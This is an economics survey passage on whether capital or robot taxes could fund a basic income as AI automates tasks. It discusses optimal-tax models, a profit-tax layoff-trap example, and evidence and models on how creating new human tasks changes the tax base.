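Recent papers on the best tax mix under partial automation disagree, in large part because they treat saving differently. Growiec and colleagues study a capital tax whose revenue is shared equally among everyone, in an economy where some essential tasks still need people. They find that income inequality keeps falling as the tax rises, up to a rate of 100%. But they deliberately leave saving unspecified and hold income before tax constant, so their result describes the first years after the tax is introduced, when the capital is still in place. They acknowledge that capital could move abroad and that owners would lobby to let the payment lag behind capital income.

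Nakatani and Miyamoto's *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) uses a model in which investment responds to taxes. The model is calibrated to the United States, and machines that displace unskilled workers become more productive in it. The tax rates on capital income and robots that maximize long-run welfare are both zero, because the welfare lost through lower investment exceeds the gain from redistribution. In a July 2026 version, the best capital-income tax is small instead of zero, while the best robot tax is still zero in the baseline. A small tax would raise far less than a basic income of 11% of GDP requires.

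In Nakatani and Miyamoto's baseline, the better policy is to cut taxes on unskilled wages and, above all, on consumption. This is nearly the opposite of Korinek and Lockwood's advice to rely on consumption taxes. The two views are closer when machines can easily replace unskilled workers, because Nakatani and Miyamoto then favour a higher consumption tax, with the revenue going to displaced workers. But Nakatani and Miyamoto compare only long-run states, so their results leave out the early decades, when a capital tax helps workers most.

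Taxes on particular kinds of capital get more support, but mostly for a limited time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that a robot tax is worthwhile while today's routine workers are still in the workforce, since they can no longer retrain. Atolia and colleagues find no case for a robot tax in their model, where workers can switch tasks and everyone receives a transfer. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a separate tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office and other cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. These taxes are meant to protect wages or keep people in suitable jobs. A tax that slowed automation would collect less, as Bayraktar's results show.

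### Does a profit tax slow automation?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a proportional tax on profits need not make firms automate less. If $\pi$ is profit and $t$ is the tax rate, the choice that maximises $\pi$ also maximises $(1-t)\pi$, so a firm that keeps half of its profit still earns the most by automating as many tasks as before. If the tax did reduce automation, it would shrink its own base, in addition to any shrinkage from lower saving.

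Their model is about a different problem, which is that firms automate too much because displaced workers are also customers. Suppose a sector has seven firms, and a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does. Each displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost wage and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so sales fall by $35 for every task automated. The firm that automates the task loses only a seventh of that, $5, so it gains $65 before the cost of fitting AI into its work. If that cost rises by $1 per task for every percentage point of tasks already automated, each firm stops at 65%. The seven firms would earn more in total if they all stopped at 35%.

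A profit tax at any rate below 100% leaves this 65% unchanged. A basic income also leaves it unchanged, because it adds the same amount to sales however many workers a firm replaces. Only a tax on each automated task, here $30, lowers automation to 35%. The profit tax's lack of effect on automation is good for a treasury that wants revenue.

The result depends on the price of AI staying at $30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tax what is left after the firm has paid all its costs, including AI, so their tax falls on something close to economic rent. A tax on all capital income also reaches the owners of the data centres. If they supply capital only at a fixed target return, they pass the tax on, and the rental price rises from 10% to 15%, as in the earlier example. If capital were the only cost of AI, automating a task would then cost $45, and each firm would stop at 50% of tasks instead of 65%.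 The 50% tax calculation held the automated share constant, so it leaves out this loss.

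## What new tasks do to the tax base

The funding calculations so far assume a fixed list of tasks, so in them automation can only take work away from people. In practice, technology also creates new tasks. Railways replaced the stagecoach but needed conductors, engineers and repairmen. Computers took over some office work and created jobs in programming and database design. When people do the new tasks, income moves back to labour and the base of a capital-income tax shrinks.

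### Old tasks out, new tasks in

*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2016) adds new tasks to Zeira's model. It orders tasks from oldest to newest and assumes that people are more productive at newer tasks, while machines are equally productive at every task they can do. The number of tasks stays the same, so each new task replaces the oldest one. For example, workers in a modern textile mill no longer run early power looms.

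Suppose an economy needs 100 tasks, numbered from oldest to newest, and machines do tasks 1 to 60. During the year, machines become able to do task 61, and somebody invents task 101, which replaces task 1. Machines now do tasks 2 to 61, which is still 60 tasks, and people do the 40 newest. If this happens every year and people are 2% more productive at each task than at the one before it, output and wages grow by 2% a year in the long run.

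Let $a$ be the fraction of all tasks that machines take over in a year, and $\nu$ the fraction that new tasks replace. The automated share then changes by

$$\Delta\beta = a - \nu.$$

When the two rates are equal, $\beta$ stays constant. A fixed saving rate also keeps the capital-output ratio constant, so by the quantity formula capital's share stays constant too. This result holds at any elasticity between tasks, whereas better machines hold down capital's share only when the elasticity is below one.

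Economic incentives can keep the rates of automation and new-task creation close. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, scientists choose between automating old tasks and inventing new ones. Higher labour costs relative to capital costs favour automation over new tasks. A burst of automation makes labour cheaper, which draws scientists towards new tasks. If a scientist can automate two tasks in the time it takes to invent one, equal rates require two thirds of scientists to work on new tasks.

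If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks because of a lucky series of inventions, capital's share of income rises for a while and then returns to its old level. A basic income that relied on the larger tax base would then lose part of its funding. If automation becomes permanently easier relative to inventing new tasks, which AI may well bring about, capital's share settles at a higher level. If capital is cheap enough relative to labour, nobody gains from inventing new tasks, and machines eventually do all the work.

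The tax could also affect this race. If it raised the rental price of capital and lowered wages, as in the earlier 50% example, automation would become less profitable in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and creating new tasks would become more profitable. The tax would then shrink its own base by shifting research from automation to new tasks, as well as by reducing saving.

### How much new work there has been

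Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated how much work machines had taken over and how much new work had appeared in the United States. No statistics count tasks, so they used labour's share of income in each private industry, with 43 industries for 1947–87 and 61 for 1987–2017. They removed the part of each change that wages and capital costs could explain, assuming an elasticity of 0.8. They then counted any remaining fall in labour's share over a five-year window as displacement by machines, and any remaining rise as new work.

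| Yearly effect | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, on labour demand | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New work, on labour demand | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of total pay per head of population | 2.5% | 1.3% |

Before 1987, new work fully offset the displacement of labour by automation. After 1987, displacement sped up and new work slowed down, which together cut labour demand by 10% over thirty years. About a third of this deterioration came from the slowdown in new work. If labour began with two thirds of income, the 10% fall moved almost 7% of output to capital, and a tax that captured a third of that would have raised a little over 2% of output.

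This method counts anything that raises labour's share beyond what prices explain as new work, including stronger unions or lower monopoly profits. If an industry automates and creates new tasks in the same five years, the method measures only the difference, so it probably underestimates both effects. Jones and Tonetti can also explain stable shares through better machines, without new tasks, so we can't work out how much new work there was from income shares alone.

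Job titles are more direct evidence. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compiled eight decades of new American job titles and linked them to census records and patents. They found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, and that inventions which help workers do their jobs lead to more new work. Using other data on job titles, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that occupations whose share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher grew about 5% faster over the next decade. But some new titles describe old work, and tasks also change within jobs that keep their titles.

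In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. Groups with 10% more new tasks had relative wages 8.5% higher and worked 26% more hours per person, so their relative earnings were about 37% higher. Groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation had relative earnings about 19% lower. These comparisons suggest that new tasks bring many more people into work, which would reduce the number who need support, but they do not measure the effect on total pay.

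Evidence that AI is creating new work on this scale is still thin. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies seventeen kinds of job that AI agents create. On one job site, it counts about 1,500 American postings for "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for "AI Workflow Designer". The United States has about 160 million workers. The paper assumes that new work makes up for 50–80% of displacement, a range based on Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of earlier automation, not on data about AI.

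*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) reports an official projection of up to 4 million new AI-related jobs in five years. The government's planning body makes this conditional on coordinated action, and there is no count of how many displaced workers would get the jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that firms may change the tasks within a job instead of hiring for a new one. Counts of new job titles would miss those changes.

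### Why adding tasks can lower output

Jones and Tonetti warn that adding tasks to a model can easily reduce output when the elasticity is below one. Every task is then essential, so a longer list spreads the same workers and machines more thinly. If an economy spreads one input evenly over $M$ tasks, output is proportional to

$$M^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}.$$

With 10% more tasks, output falls by 17% if the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and rises by 10% if it is 2. Nayebi's capability parameter lowers output for the same reason.

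Acemoglu and Restrepo keep the number of tasks constant. In their model, firms adopt a new task only if people can do it more cheaply than machines do the task it replaces. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks unchanged and let people invent new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In their model, a new procedure makes workers or machines more productive at an existing task. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, but it was much more complicated and many of its predictions were the same.

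The choice between these approaches matters for the tax. The next table uses the earlier economy, with four units of capital, one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.5, and starts with machines doing 60% of tasks.

| Change | Output | Capital's share | Wage | Revenue at one-third capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 36% | 2.56 | 12.0% |
| New human tasks replace a tenth of all tasks | 4.02 | 25% | 3.01 | 8.4% |
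| The same number of human tasks is added to the list | 2.94 | 26% | 2.16 | 8.8% |
| New procedures double workers' productivity | 5.88 | 53% | 2.77 | 17.6% |

In the second row, people are ten times as productive at the new tasks as at the old ones. The wage starts at about seven times the rental price of capital, so a new task would not be worth adopting if people were less than seven times as productive at it. Replacing tasks takes revenue below the 11% of output that the basic income costs. Adding tasks has nearly the same effect on revenue, but it also cuts output by a quarter.

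New procedures for workers have the opposite effect on the tax base from new tasks. They make human work less scarce, which raises capital's share at this elasticity. It's not always obvious whether a change is a new task or a new procedure. "Radiology technician" was a new job title in 1990, and we could call scanning patients a new task or a new procedure for diagnosing illness. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that labour's share rose in some industries by more than prices explain, which is evidence for new tasks if we attribute the unexplained rise to them, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do.

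### Which way the fixed list biases the result

Nayebi calls the fixed set of tasks a conservative assumption because it leaves out any new jobs that might absorb displaced workers. The assumption is pessimistic about jobs, but it makes the basic income look easier to fund. In the corrected version of the formula, machines start with 42% of tasks and have to reach 74% at one-third capture, so they must take over another 32% of all tasks. If new human tasks replaced a tenth of the list in the meantime, machines would have to take over 42% instead of 32%.

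Wossnig simulated how new tasks affect income shares in an economy of 2,000 households. Robots and AI start by doing half the tasks in their parts of the economy and end up doing 95% and 99% respectively. Labour's share settles at about 40% of output without new tasks and about 60% when new tasks balance automation. Output is lower in the second case because moving income to workers reduces saving. Wossnig assumes that new tasks are only as productive as the ones machines took over, so they do not raise output themselves. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model they do, so the simulation gives a pessimistic estimate of their effect on growth.

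The next table applies a capture rate of one third and the European labour tax rate of 37% to these two outcomes, then subtracts the 28.6% of output that these taxes already raise for current spending.

| % of output | No new tasks | New tasks balance automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share | 40 | 60 |
| Revenue from capital | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Revenue from labour | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| Total revenue | 34.8 | 35.5 |
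| Left for a basic income | 6.2 | 6.9 |

New tasks would cut the income of a fund that received only the capital tax by a third, although the fund could still pay out 11% of output. The government as a whole would be slightly better off, because it taxes wages a little more heavily than capital. Neither the fund nor the government would have enough for the basic income. If the government took only 19.6% of capital income, as European states do now, new tasks would improve its budget by 3.5% of output.

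Leaving out new tasks makes the simple funding condition look too easy to meet. In the full budget, the omission causes only a small error at high capture rates, and at low ones it makes the basic income look harder to fund than it is. In most of Wossnig's experiments, about 13% of output leaves the country as licence fees to foreign AI companies. If those fees were not taxed, the capital tax would raise 15.7% of output without new tasks but only 9% with them, which is less than the basic income costs.

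New tasks also reduce the number of people who need the payment. A universal payment costs 11% of GDP however many people have jobs, but a payment only to the unemployed costs less when fewer people are unemployed. In Wossnig's model, unemployment approaches half the workforce without new tasks and settles at 10–20% when new tasks balance automation. The two cases also assume that different shares of displacement become unemployment, and Wossnig describes this share as the least well-grounded number in the model. Paying $12,000 a year to each unemployed American would cost about 3.5% of GDP if half the workforce were unemployed and about 1.1% if 15% were.

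New tasks would therefore reduce what a government needs to spend on supporting displaced workers and, unless it taxed capital much more heavily than labour, increase its revenue. But a government that had promised everyone a fixed share of GDP, paid for only by a tax on capital, would find that promise harder to keep.

In Wossnig's central calibration, new tasks replace about half of the lost work, in line with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1987–2017. That is a reasonable starting point, but the estimates cover a period before generative AI.

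### If AI learns the new tasks too

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that engines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. They assume this in their model, and AI could make the assumption false. Earlier machines each did one job, so people could do each new kind of work until engineers designed a machine for it. A general AI system could learn a new task soon after it appeared. Some new tasks may never go to people, and Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated detection as an example of a new task that suits capital.

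How long people keep a new task then becomes the important number. If new tasks replace a fraction $\nu$ of the list each year and people do each one for $T$ years before machines take it over, the fraction of tasks that people do in the long run is

$$1-\beta = \nu T.$$

When new tasks replace 1% of the list each year, people eventually do 40% of tasks if they keep each new one for 40 years, 10% if they keep it for ten and 2% if they keep it for two. With an elasticity of one, capital's share of income is 60%, 90% and 98% in these cases, and a tax that captures one-third of capital income raises between 20% and 33% of output. AI that learned new tasks quickly would therefore bring the economy back towards the fixed-list result, with a large tax base and many people who need the payments.

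AI could also help people invent new tasks faster. If new tasks replaced 4% of all tasks each year and people kept each one for only ten years, people would again do 40% of all tasks. But workers would have to change occupations far more often, and the formula leaves out the burden of doing so. The market tends to correct itself because cheaper labour encourages scientists to invent work for people, but this doesn't help if AI can do the new work for less than people can live on.

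In 1965 the economic historian Robert Heilbroner expected machines to make human labour redundant, which has not happened. Autor and colleagues argue that the evidence contradicts the idea of a fixed set of human tasks. But all of that evidence comes from machines that could not take on new work by themselves, so it is a weak guide to how long people will keep a new task once AI can learn it. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use generative AI in their jobs, leaves the question of which new jobs will emerge to future research.

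Even if people end up with almost no tasks, their total pay doesn't have to fall. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income depends on how fast the set of tasks people do shrinks compared with how fast the remaining work gains value from better tools and more capital. If that set shrinks by 5% a year and the value of the remaining work rises by 6%, total pay grows by about 1% a year. If output grows faster than that, labour's share of income still falls towards zero and nearly all income becomes capital income. A tax on capital could then fund a large basic income while workers as a group earned more than before, though the people who still had work might be a small minority.
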